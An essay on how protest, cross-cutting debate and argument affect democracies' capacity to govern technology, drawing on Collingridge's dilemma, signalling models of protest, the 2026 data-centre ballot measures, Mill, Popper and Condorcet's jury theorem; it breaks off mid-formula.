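# Cross-cutting debate and the capacity of democracies to govern technology

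## What is meant by cross-cutting debate and by the capacity to govern technology

Democracies decide in public how to treat a powerful technology, and people fight over the decision. Contention is the general word for that fight, whether by argument, protest, lawsuits, campaigns or votes. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a fight over an algorithm for deciding which patients in the United States would receive donated kidneys. The weight the algorithm gave to age or medical history could determine who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families with other ideas of fairness later joined it. After a decade of argument, they reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

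There are two rival accounts of what happens in such a decade. In the hopeful one, contention provides feedback that corrects errors. People who live with a technology know things its designers don't, opponents have good reason to look for each other's mistakes, and officials who must answer both sides write a better rule. In the gloomy one, contention divides and paralyses. People choose a side and then accept the facts that suit it, the camps come to dislike each other, and anyone with a lawyer can delay a decision while the technology spreads. The kidney dispute gives some support to both accounts. Patients and families changed the terms of the argument, but the dispute lasted ten years, which is a very long time for people on a waiting list.

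### Two meanings of "cross-cutting"

Political scientists often say that debate does more good when it is "cross-cutting", and they mean two different things by the word.

Diana Mutz uses it for a person's contact with political views that conflict with their own. She had set out to test the benefits that theorists claim for deliberation, but, as Mutz (2013) recalls in *Reflections on Hearing the Other Side, in Theory and in Practice*, scholars defined deliberation so inconsistently, and in such complicated ways, that she narrowed her study to one essential component: how far people meet opposing views. A Republican who talks politics every day with a Democratic colleague has a lot of this cross-cutting exposure. (Mutz also found that people with more of it tend to take less part in campaigns and elections.)

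The older meaning concerns the pattern of conflicts across a society rather than particular conversations. Seymour Martin Lipset argued in *Political Man* (1960) that democracies are more stable when people's loyalties pull them in different directions, so that a worker might side with the left on wages and with a conservative church on schools. Opponents on one issue may then need each other as allies on another, which gives them a reason not to treat each other as enemies. David Truman had made a related argument in *The Governmental Process* (1951), that people who belong to several interest groups restrain each group's demands. Debate is cross-cutting in this sense when the sides do not follow existing party or class lines.

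A society can have exposure to opposing views without having lines of conflict that cross, and the reverse. In a town of 100 voters, 50 in each party, 50 people might want a new nuclear reactor and 50 oppose it. If one party is entirely for the reactor and the other entirely against, but members of both share workplaces and bars and argue about it all week, exposure is high but the lines of conflict do not cross. If instead each party splits 25 to 25, but supporters live on one bank of the river, opponents live on the other, and the two groups never talk, the lines cross perfectly but no one hears an opposing argument. Evidence that conversation with opponents makes people more tolerant would help identify what is missing in the second case, but not how to weaken the link between party and opinion in the first.

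### Deliberation, polarisation and sorting

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons for and against an option before judging it, as when residents spend a weekend questioning an engineer and a critic about a nuclear waste site and only then vote. It requires more than exposure to opposing views, which two neighbours can get from a shouting match without weighing any reasons.

Mutz doubts that deliberation and partisanship are as distinct as theorists of deliberation often think. The point of deliberating is that people influence one another, so it is odd to welcome influence in a citizens' meeting and object to it inside a party. Partisans are also the best-informed part of the electorate, according to surveys. By partisanship, she means support for any controversial cause, with or without a party behind it, which would include most people who take part in disputes over a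 technology.

Two forms of political division are easy to confuse. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy. Suppose a survey asks how strictly the state should license gene-edited crops, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the two parties' average answers move from 4 and 6 to 2 and 8, issue polarisation has grown. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the other party. A father who would hate his daughter to marry a supporter of the other party feels it, even if both men want the same rules for crops.

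Party sorting happens when views on an issue come to line up with party membership. In the town with the river, sorting has happened when the 25–25 split inside each party becomes 45–5 in one and 5–45 in the other. Some people have changed their minds and others have changed their party, but the town still has 50 supporters and 50 opponents, and no one has necessarily become more extreme. Because the party averages have moved apart, a pollster who looked only at averages would report that the town was growing more polarised. Sorting destroys cross-cutting in Lipset's sense, but it may leave exposure unchanged.

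### Feedback, and who supplies it

Feedback is information about a decision's effects that returns to the decision-makers and changes what they do next. A feedback system senses an effect, compares it with a goal and acts, all of which takes time. The standard example, used in *Feedback* by the Institute for the Study of Complex Systems, is a household thermostat, which senses the air temperature and switches the furnace on or off. In government, inspectors, reporters or protesters may do the sensing, and the response may take years.

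Engineers distinguish negative from positive feedback, terms that don't mean bad and good. In the definitions that the Principia Cybernetica Web collects, negative feedback reduces the deviation from a goal, while positive feedback amplifies a deviation, as when a growing city creates opportunities that draw in more people. The two rival accounts of contention fit this distinction fairly well. A complaint that leads a regulator to fix a faulty rule is negative feedback. When two camps grow angrier because each sees the other's anger, the result is harmful positive feedback.

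The political scientist Karl Deutsch brought this vocabulary into the study of politics in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He owed much of it to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who developed cybernetics, the study of control through communication. Wiener worked down the hall from him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, according to Taylor and Russett (2020), in *Karl W. Deutsch*, visited the Deutsch home every Sunday. In Deutsch's model, as Seibel (2012) describes it in *Berechnendes Regieren*, a state has receptors that take in information about its surroundings. The state filters that information and passes it to a decision centre, which compares it with selected memories of past actions and their results. The centre then issues instructions, and the receptors take in the results as new information.

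Deutsch's central thesis was that a system cannot survive for long if something blocks or misdirects its learning. Power does not solve this problem and may make it worse, since a very strong government can lose its sensitivity to its surroundings. He suggested that one could write the history of revolutions as a history of governments badly informed about their own countries, and he called the Soviet Union "all mouth and no ear". He also wanted government to do more than hold a steady course. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) notes his interest in the ability to invent new policies for new conditions. Deutsch told an audience in Frankfurt that there are no cathedrals without quarries, meaning that such invention first needs destructive criticism.

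The thermostat comparison has a serious weakness, because a thermostat's target has already been set. Seibel observes that most of the political cybernetics of the period failed because people did not agree about what happiness or prosperity were, so no calculation could steer towards them. People in disputes over technology also disagree about goals. A surgeon and a donor's widow may accept the same survival figures and still disagree about what a fair share of kidneys is. Contention therefore involves both signalling that something has gone wrong and arguing over what would count as right. Only the signalling resembles a thermostat, and evidence that protests carry useful information does not show that they help people to agree on a goal.

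A signal can also arrive without having any effect. The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* argues that power arrangements can distort the feedback loop or cause it to be ignored, so better communication is necessary but not enough. *Momentum and control*, a conceptual paper on cybernetics and democracy, adds that delays can overwhelm the feedback that control depends on.

In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey argued that what people do has consequences for others, some of whom notice and try to secure the good consequences and avoid the bad. Everyone affected by a problem belongs to a potential public, which becomes an actual one when its members recognise the problem and act on it together. Kidney patients, for example, had a stake in allocation rules long before they had any say in them. Dewey worried that industrial technology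 scattered its consequences so widely that the people affected could no longer find one another. His account also implies that publics form after somebody has noticed the consequences, so their feedback on a new technology may come late.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, deals with the timing of efforts to control technology. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reports that he began from two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms: people must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. His dilemma is that the two conditions are seldom met at the same time. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), from the Technology Liberation Front, quotes a version that begins, "When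 change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the trouble with lead in petrol. Seventy years later the harms were well known, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, stresses that entrenchment is also political, because a widely used technology creates groups with an interest in keeping it, and they resist change.

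Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised societies to prefer decisions that they could cheaply undo, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle among his cases. They also discuss two of his views that people who cite the dilemma usually leave out. He wanted the public to keep scrutinising past decisions for as long as debate was possible, and he thought that learning by trial and error required interest groups that share power, "each having a veto". So although he wrote the best-known argument about the drawbacks of acting late, he on the whole favoured contention. He did not say, though, who counts as an affected party or how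 such people could gain influence over those with more power.

Croy sees a problem with the advice to stay flexible. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution either. Flexibility costs money, and a developer can't tell how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. When time is short, as in the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible course may be quite reasonable. Croy responds that ignorance is not total. The effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908, and most technologies lie somewhere in between.

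Experience since 1980 supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new machines often do harm through mechanisms that chemists already understand, such as pollutants from combustion. Regulation of such risks tends to lag and then catch up, which is tolerable if the environment can withstand the delay and the damage is reversible. The article finds control harder where scientists have only just identified the mechanism of harm, where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI fits the last description closely. The dilemma therefore looks more like a tendency than a law, and it is strongest for the technologies people now argue about most.

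### Five parts of the capacity to govern

Governing a technology requires at least Collingridge's two conditions, knowledge and the ability to change course. The UCLA Law Review article divides the ability to change course into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the means to build political support. For judging the effects of contention, it is more useful to divide capacity into the tasks of detecting harm, choosing a sound rule, deciding in time, securing compliance and revising the rule later. A dispute may help with one task and hinder another, so each needs its own measure.

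The obvious measure of detection is the time between the first injuries and the day a responsible body acknowledges them. False alarms must also be counted, because otherwise an agency that raised the alarm about everything would score perfectly. Genus and Stirling describe a failure that Collingridge named after Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. When a few experts dominate a field, there may be nobody well placed to contradict them.

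Soundness is the hardest of the five to measure, because people who want different things will grade the same rule differently. One can still check whether later evidence supported the facts behind the rule, and whether harm fell more than under the alternatives. The UCLA Law Review article cites estimates that yearly deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. This is good evidence that the controls worked, but it doesn't show whether stricter ones would have been worth their cost. The article also describes a bias that Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters identified in fisheries, where political pressure favours the optimistic guess when nobody knows the sustainable catch.

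Whether a decision came in time is better judged by how much of the technology was already in use when the rule took effect than by how many years had passed, because the amount in use roughly determines the cost of changing it. Years are a poorer measure because two may be too slow for software while ten may be soon enough for a dam. Americans, for example, had put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

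Researchers can measure compliance by the share of firms that inspectors find within the rules. Directly measuring what the rule is meant to limit is better, because a firm can file perfect paperwork and go on polluting. Another sign of compliance is whether the people who lost the debate obey the rule without a long campaign of lawsuits and evasion. If they do, the rule has a kind of acceptance that a faster decision might have lacked.

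Collingridge's measures of revision are how long it takes to discover a mistake, how much it costs to apply the remedy (his "control cost"), and how much people lose in the meantime. For a law, that means counting the years between solid contrary evidence and an amendment, and the money that firms and agencies have sunk into the old version.

By these standards, the kidney debate took too long, but its outcome was fairly well accepted. Neither the length of the debate nor the relief when it ended shows whether the final formula was sounder than one the doctors would have written alone.

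## How protest tells a government about harm

Of the five tasks, protest helps most with detecting harm, because officials seldom live with the effects of what they approve. A family whose tap water has turned brown knows something the environment ministry may not learn until its next survey. The family could send an email, but emails take almost no effort to send and the ministry gets thousands of them. If the parents give up a Saturday to stand outside the town hall, an official can at least infer that the water bothers them more than losing the Saturday does.

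### The signalling argument

Political scientists have built formal models based on this inference, in which each person affected by a decision has a little information that officials lack. Protesting takes time and money and can lead to the loss of a job, so people who have seen little harm mostly stay at home. More people therefore protest when the harm is real, and officials can infer the harm from the turnout.

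One absence hardly changes a crowd, and the family gets clean water whether or not it marched, so it is not obvious why anyone would go. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, showed that selfish, rational people may still have a reason to protest if a political leader takes a cue from the size of the movement. But much of what people know never reaches the leader. Some extremists protest whether or not they have seen harm, in order to push the leader their way, while others stay at home in the hope of gaining from an uninformed decision. Moderates who barely mind which policy wins do not think protesting is worth the trouble. The leader therefore learns from the activist moderates, who care enough to march but do so only if they have seen harm. She subtracts the number of extremists she expected from the turnout and changes policy if the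 estimated number of activist moderates passes a threshold. On this reasoning, a small march by first-time protesters can be better evidence of harm than a large march by regular protesters.

Protest can also work by informing voters, even if the people in office ignore it. In *Information Aggregation Through Costly Political Action*, another of Lohmann's models, an incumbent is committed to the status quo and a challenger promises to change it. Voters see how many people have taken action, revise their view of the change and vote accordingly.

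### A worked example

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a plant is contaminating the water of a town of 1,000 people. From experience, she expects about 20 protesters if it is and about 10 if it isn't. Then 18 turn up.

If the residents decide separately, the chance of each turnout follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of unlikely and independent events. The chance of exactly 18 protesters is about 8.4% if there is harm and 0.7% if there is none. The ratio of these two chances, called the likelihood ratio, is about 12. The official's starting odds of harm were 30 to 70. Multiplying them by 12 gives 360 to 70, or about an 84% chance of harm. Fourteen protesters would have lowered her estimate to 24%, even though 14 is more than she expected from a safe plant.

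Suppose instead that the 18 people came as six organised groups of three, and each group made one decision for all its members. The official then has six pieces of evidence, not 18. She would expect 6.7 groups if there is harm and 3.3 if there is none, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2.3 and the chance of harm rises to about 49%. Even 24 people in groups of three would be weaker evidence than 18 who decided separately.

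Paid and automated participation does more damage. If six of the 18 protesters were paid and would have come whatever the state of the water, only the other 12 are informative, and the chance of harm drops to about 7%. An official who doesn't know about the payment will still put it at 84%. Counting public comments is also close to useless when submitting one takes no effort. The American telecoms regulator faced this problem in 2017, when it invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had generated 7.7 million of them with software.

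The calculation also depends on the official expecting the right turnout. In a poorer district, where people work weekends and can't pay for childcare, perhaps only half as many will protest, 10 if there is harm and 5 if there is none. Nine protesters there should raise the official's estimate of the chance of harm to about 60%. An official who expects the same turnout as in the richer town will put it at 1%.

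There is some evidence that legislators take into account how hard it is for a group to protest. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2020) compared roll-call votes in three US Congresses of the 1990s with *New York Times* reports of protests over civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties. Legislators were more likely to support the preferences of protesters than of people who did not protest, and more likely to support low-income, minority and grassroots protesters than better-resourced ones. The signalling argument predicts this, since the same march is harder for a poor group to hold. But a poor group's protest probably has to be unusual for the *New York Times* to report it, so the result may not hold for the many protests that went unreported.

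### When turnout carries no information

Battaglini (2017) proved in *Public Protests and Policy Making* that if each citizen's own information is too imprecise, protest cannot convey any of it to the policymaker. This is true however many informed citizens there are, and even if they and the policymaker want nearly the same thing.

*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) explains the reason with a simpler model. A resident who cares only about the outcome should consider the one case in which her presence matters, where the crowd is just short of the size that would change the official's mind. Because the official is reluctant to act, a crowd that can almost persuade the official must be strong evidence of harm, and more than enough to persuade a resident who was readier to act from the start. So the resident should join even if her own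 water is clear. But if everyone reasons like this, people with clear water protest as readily as people with brown water, and the official has no reason to pay attention to the turnout.

Their condition can be written in one line. Let W be the official's gain from acting when there is harm, divided by her loss from acting when there is none. Let w be the same ratio for residents, and r the chance that a resident's own observation is right. If harm and no harm are equally likely at the outset, protest can carry information only if

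W / w ≥ ((1 − r) / r)²

Suppose the official thinks that closing a safe plant is three times as bad as leaving a harmful one open, while residents think the two mistakes are equally bad. Then W is 1/3, w is 1, and each resident has to be right at least 63% of the time. That may be easy when the harm is brown water, but it is hard when the harm is a slight rise in cancer rates, which no household can observe for itself.

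Elections avoid the problem because the rule for deciding the result is set beforehand. Officials facing a protest usually can't commit to obeying a crowd of a given size, so they decide afterwards whether it has convinced them.

Organised groups did badly in the worked example, but they can help here. If neighbours compare their water before deciding whether to protest, five people who all have clear water hold much better evidence than one. They may then stay at home even when they suspect that a large crowd is forming, which makes their absence informative. The drawback, as already described, is that a group that acts together provides only one signal. An association that collects readings from its members' taps is therefore more useful to an official than one that only brings its members to a protest.

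Battaglini and colleagues also tested the model in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants playing citizens received private hints about the true state of affairs and chose whether to protest, and a participant playing the policymaker saw how many did. When the two sides' interests conflicted strongly, protests became less informative and policymakers gave them less attention. Sharing hints within groups partly offset this. Citizens still revealed more than the theory predicted. Overconfidence could explain that, because people who trust their own hints too much will act on them even when strict calculation would favor following the crowd. Real protesters are probably quite overconfident too, which would make their protests more informative.

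### Do politicians respond to the information or to the pressure?

Gillion's *The Political Power of Protest* found that civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s had a small but detectable effect on legislators in Congress. He told Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, that "there's great information in protests that helps politicians". A protest was more salient to members of Congress if it lasted longer than a day, drew more than 100 people, had political organisations behind it, or involved police, arrests, injuries, damage or a death.

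That list seems to conflict with the worked example, in which organisation weakened the evidence of harm. The two are compatible if politicians also want to learn about threats to their seats. An organisation that can draw a large crowd to a protest can also canvass before an election, so its presence is good evidence of such a threat.

A study of the Tea Party, the American conservative movement against taxes and big government, comes close to separating the two. On 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies across the country. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that were equally likely to have rain but stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, so it worked rather like a random cut in rally size.

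In the 2010 House elections, the Republican vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher in dry counties, and each additional protester corresponded to roughly 12 additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote among the 24 that a conservative group scored in 2010. Democratic incumbents in those districts were 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire.

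Madestam and colleagues found that the rallies' effect did not fade. Eighteen months later, strong support for the Tea Party was about 6 percentage points higher in districts where the day of the rallies had been dry, against an average of 12%. They consider this difficult to reconcile with Lohmann's account. If rallies only revealed what people already believed, the effect of dry weather should have been small and brief, because the weather was unrelated to a district's opinions and politicians would soon have had better evidence from polls and town meetings. They think the rallies introduced people to one another, who then organised, donated and persuaded their neighbours.

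The success of a protest is poor evidence that the protest was right about anything, which matters for the hopeful account of contention. Dry weather on the afternoon of the protests changed votes in Congress without giving anyone new facts about taxes.

Mellon criticizes this method in *Rain, rain, go away*, which reviews 289 studies and identifies 194 ways weather might affect outcomes other than through the route researchers had assumed. Madestam and colleagues repeated their analysis with rain on other April days since 1980 and never found an overall effect as large. That makes coincidence unlikely but does not rule out every other route, and they accept that dry weather may have increased press coverage directly.

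### Violence

Violent protest gets attention but tends to change the subject. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, compared U.S. counties within 100 miles of a recent black-led protest with similar counties farther away, using protests from 1960 to 1972. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while nearby violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points. The Democrats were by then the party of civil rights, so violence moved votes against what the protesters wanted.

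News coverage helps explain the difference. Front pages mentioned civil rights more in periods of nonviolent protest, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters were violent, headlines about riots followed, and so did public concern about crime and disorder. An official who read the papers in 1967 would have learned much more about white voters' fear than about the housing, policing and poverty in the neighbourhoods that burned.

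Wasow also used rainfall to study the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, and estimated that they lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby, mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Simpler comparisons put the drop at less than 2 points. Using an estimate near the lower figure, he simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence, and Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the time. Mellon's objection also applies to these rainfall estimates, but the simpler comparisons don't rely on rainfall and still show a drop.

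This pattern may not always hold. Ryan Enos and two colleagues, whose work Wasow cites, found that the violent protest in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and shifted votes on certain education measures in a liberal direction. Enos also warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial attitudes have changed broadly since the 1960s and that the destruction in that decade was far greater than anything recent.

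WIRED reported in November 2025 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat it linked to someone formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI. News coverage treated the incident as a security matter and gave much less space to the group's argument about the technology. Wasow's account would predict this, though one incident can hardly test it.

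Peaceful protest has also become less effective, at least in its most ambitious form. A 2008 comparison by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that since 2010 the figures had fallen below 34% for nonviolent campaigns and to 8% for violent ones. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had also fallen, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. These campaigns sought to topple governments or win independence, often under authoritarian rule, so they are a weak guide to what happens when residents of a democracy object to a power line. Chenoweth partly attributes the decline to movements relying too heavily on street demonstrations, which are easier to organise online than strikes or boycotts, and this may apply to protests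 in democracies too. If a march takes less effort to arrange, its size is weaker evidence of how much people care.

### Telling useful protest from dangerous protest

Fishman (2024), in *Deepening or Endangering Democracy*, proposes two tests for protests. Protesters must not assault or physically intimidate office-holders, and they must not try to choose who holds office, which is for elections to decide. King's 1963 March on Washington passes both tests. Mussolini's 1922 March on Rome and the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 fail both.

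Fishman rejects two simpler rules. The first would forbid protest inside legislatures. But in 2023 supporters of gun control protested peacefully inside Tennessee's Capitol, and he thinks the state House did more harm to democracy than they did when it expelled two members who had joined them. The rule also wouldn't cover violence elsewhere, such as the attacks by Mussolini's squads on opponents in their own homes. The second rule would ask whether protesters believe in democracy. Many people are ambivalent about democracy, and their conduct is easier to judge than their convictions.

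Fishman comes closest to evidence when he compares Portugal and Spain. Portuguese politicians of left and right generally accept that they should hear demonstrators, while Spain's constitution forbids people to bring petitions to parliament by demonstration. In autumn 2012 a right-wing Portuguese government withdrew a plan that would have shifted income from employees to employers, citing the huge demonstrations. Portugal also came out of the recession with more trust in its institutions than Spain. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much, but the 2012 reversal is a clear case of protest working as negative feedback.

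The tests were made for states, and they fit disputes over technology imperfectly. Company executives and engineers, who hold no public office, make many of the important decisions about AI. Read literally, the first test does not cover threats against them, though it is hard to see why such threats should be any more acceptable than threats against officials.

### The data centre disputes

The largest recent body of evidence comes from data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that American voters worry about the centres' use of electricity, water and land, the noise of cooling systems and generators, and the strain on local grids. The centres also bring investment, jobs and property tax. Residents have also complained of secrecy, because developers often ask local officials to sign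 non-disclosure agreements during negotiations.

On 3 November 2026 these complaints reached the ballot in 41 local measures, and voters favoured limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a count for the election-tracking organisation Ballotpedia, gives the details. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres:

| Measures that voters approved | Number |
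|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large centres only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 |
| Zoning rules | 2 |
| Requirements for voter approval of large projects | 2 |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 |

Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. In Ashville, Ohio, for instance, they rejected terms that would have guided the village's negotiations with a developer. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments. Six earlier local votes in 2026 had all gone against data centres.

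Forty out of 41 is weaker evidence than it looks because the measures were not independent. Ohio had 21 of them, including four rezonings in the town of Wilmington, and Illinois had seven. Neighbouring campaigns can copy each other's leaflets and arguments. The towns were also not a random sample, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where there is already a dispute. However, discontent in Ohio extended well beyond the towns that voted. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, which Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

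A binding vote has an advantage over a march because it commits officials in advance to obey the result, a commitment missing from the protests Battaglini studies. The Illinois measures were only advisory, so officials there still have to decide how much weight to give them.

European campaigners followed within two days. Euronews' *Protesters across Europe to call for freeze on energy-hungry data centres* (2026) reported planned protests for a moratorium on new large centres, a demand backed by more than 100 organisations. By the logic of the worked example, a joint call from 100 organisations is much weaker evidence of harm than 100 separate calls, unless the members have pooled what they know about their own grids and rivers.

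How much officials could learn about harm from these complaints depends on whether the people complaining have experienced it. People who live beside one of Ohio's 200 or so working data centres know how loud it is, but people voting on a centre that hasn't been built yet have no such experience. Their votes mainly show what they are willing to accept, which is useful to know but is not evidence of harm.

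A town's vote also addresses some of the complaints poorly. It can keep a noisy building off a particular street, but it can do little about electricity bills, because utilities spread the cost of new power plants and lines over a wide area, and a centre that moves ten miles down the road may draw on the same grid. The dispute in New York is over a statewide moratorium, which is closer to the scale on which regulators set electricity prices but also stops projects in towns that would welcome them.

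The votes are very weak evidence of what people think about AI itself, because the measures concern megawatts, acres, gallons and dollars. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters' approval for any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day, a rule that would apply equally to a steelworks. None of the measures that Bonatesta describes was about whether AI companies should test their models, pay the writers whose work they use or slow down. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but dreads the hum of a substation would vote the same way as someone who fears that AI will end civilisation.

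Suppose a town would vote for limits 90% of the time if its residents were afraid of AI, and 80% if they cared only about noise and bills. The likelihood ratio is then 1.125, so an official who thought there was a 30% chance that residents feared AI should raise that estimate to no more than 33% after a vote for limits. A vote on a rule about AI models would be far more informative, as would a survey that asked separately about the building and the technology.

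## How argument between opponents finds mistakes

The votes on data centres could not settle whether particular objections were right, such as the claim that a new centre would raise household electricity bills. Somebody has to check such claims, and the person with the most reason to do so is usually an opponent of whoever made them. If a developer promises 200 permanent jobs, the neighbours' lawyer is much more likely than the developer to look for evidence that the true number is 40.

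### Mill and Popper on error

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for hearing opponents in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging, and the hundredth is only better by comparison. But he thought people could correct their errors through experience and discussion. Experience alone is not enough, because people have to argue about what it means.

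Mill gave four reasons for letting people dispute an accepted opinion. It may be false. It may be only part of the truth, with the dissenters holding some of the rest, which he thought was the most common case. If it is wholly true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding why it is true. In time they may forget what it means and repeat the words without acting on them.

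Mill argued that a government may act on the opinion it believes true while a dispute goes on, provided it leaves people free to refute that opinion. By this rule, an agency could license a reactor over its critics' objections, but it could not stop them from publishing. Mill thought an opinion deserves trust only if it has survived open challenge, and Kehoe's threshold for lead had hardly faced any.

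Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and press them as hard as they can, rather than rely on a teacher's summary. But he conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He believed the benefit goes to calmer bystanders, so a study that measures only whether the debaters changed their minds could miss it.

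Mill did not believe that an opinion prevails just because it is true. He counted at least twenty times that authorities had put down the Reformation before Luther, and he thought truth's only real advantage was that people kept rediscovering it. That advantage helps little in a dispute over technology, because if a society takes fifty years to rediscover a warning, the technology may be too entrenched to change.

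The philosopher of science Karl Popper applied a similar view of error to institutions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes his "open society" as one whose people examine their own values and institutions in the critical spirit of natural science. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he favoured piecemeal reforms over plans to remake a whole society, because people can see what a small reform has done and correct it. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to undo closely resembles Popper's case for piecemeal reform.

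Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, argued that political theory since Plato had asked who should rule, when it should have asked how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Majorities make mistakes and no constitution can prevent them, so it matters most that voters can dismiss a government. Popper wanted election day to be a "Day of Judgment", when the government answers for its record and the opposition explains what the government should have done instead. He therefore preferred two-party systems. He thought coalition partners could avoid responsibility, whereas a party that lost two or three elections in a row would search frantically for new ideas.

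Elections, though, are a slow and imprecise way to find mistakes about a technology. A voter who thinks the government botched its rules on gene-edited crops has only one vote to judge those rules, taxes and the hospitals. Popper also gave no data for his claim that parties in two-party countries are more self-critical, and a defeated party may blame its advertisements rather than its policies.

### Better judgment and the right to speak

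People who defend dissent often conflate the claim that it improves judgment with the claim that people have a right to it whether or not anyone else gains. Mill made both claims. He called the power to silence an opinion illegitimate, even if only one person held that opinion and everyone else disagreed. But most of his argument concerns the harm to everyone else, because silencing an opinion may deprive them of a truth. Popper refused to base democracy on a right of the people to rule, but he added that even a benevolent dictator would rob others of responsibility, and so of their rights and duties.

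If the patients in the kidney dispute had left the formula unchanged or made it slightly worse, the claim that argument improves judgment would not have justified inviting them. The committee might still have owed them a hearing because their lives depended on its choice. But a right to speak does not entitle anyone to delay a decision for ten years. Mathematics and experiments can test only the claim about judgment.

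### Counting votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the result now called the jury theorem. Suppose that one of two options is correct, that each of n voters (n being odd) has the same chance p of choosing it, and that p is above one half. Suppose also that the voters' errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

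over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. This chance is higher than p when there are at least three voters, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

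The theorem does not model argument, because its voters never speak to one another. But it does show how argument might help, by making each voter more accurate, or hurt, by making their errors less independent.

Suppose the 101 voters get their opinions from five independent newspapers, each with about 20 readers who believe whatever it prints. If each paper is right 55% of the time, there are effectively only five votes, and the majority is right about 59% of the time, only slightly better than a single voter. An official who counts protesters faces the same problem when they arrive in organised groups.

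Misleading evidence that everyone shares is worse, because extra voters can't overcome it. Suppose that on three questions out of four the published evidence supports the right answer, and each voter has a 65% chance of being right. On the fourth question the evidence is misleading, and each voter has a 25% chance. The average chance is still 55%. But a majority of 101 voters is almost always right on the first three questions and almost always wrong on the fourth, so it is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of a million would do no better. A critic who exposed the misleading study would help much more than another thousand voters who had read it.

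### Averaging estimates

Many disputes over technology are about quantities, such as how much power a data centre will draw. Let m be the average of a group's estimates xᵢ, and t the true value. Then

(m − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

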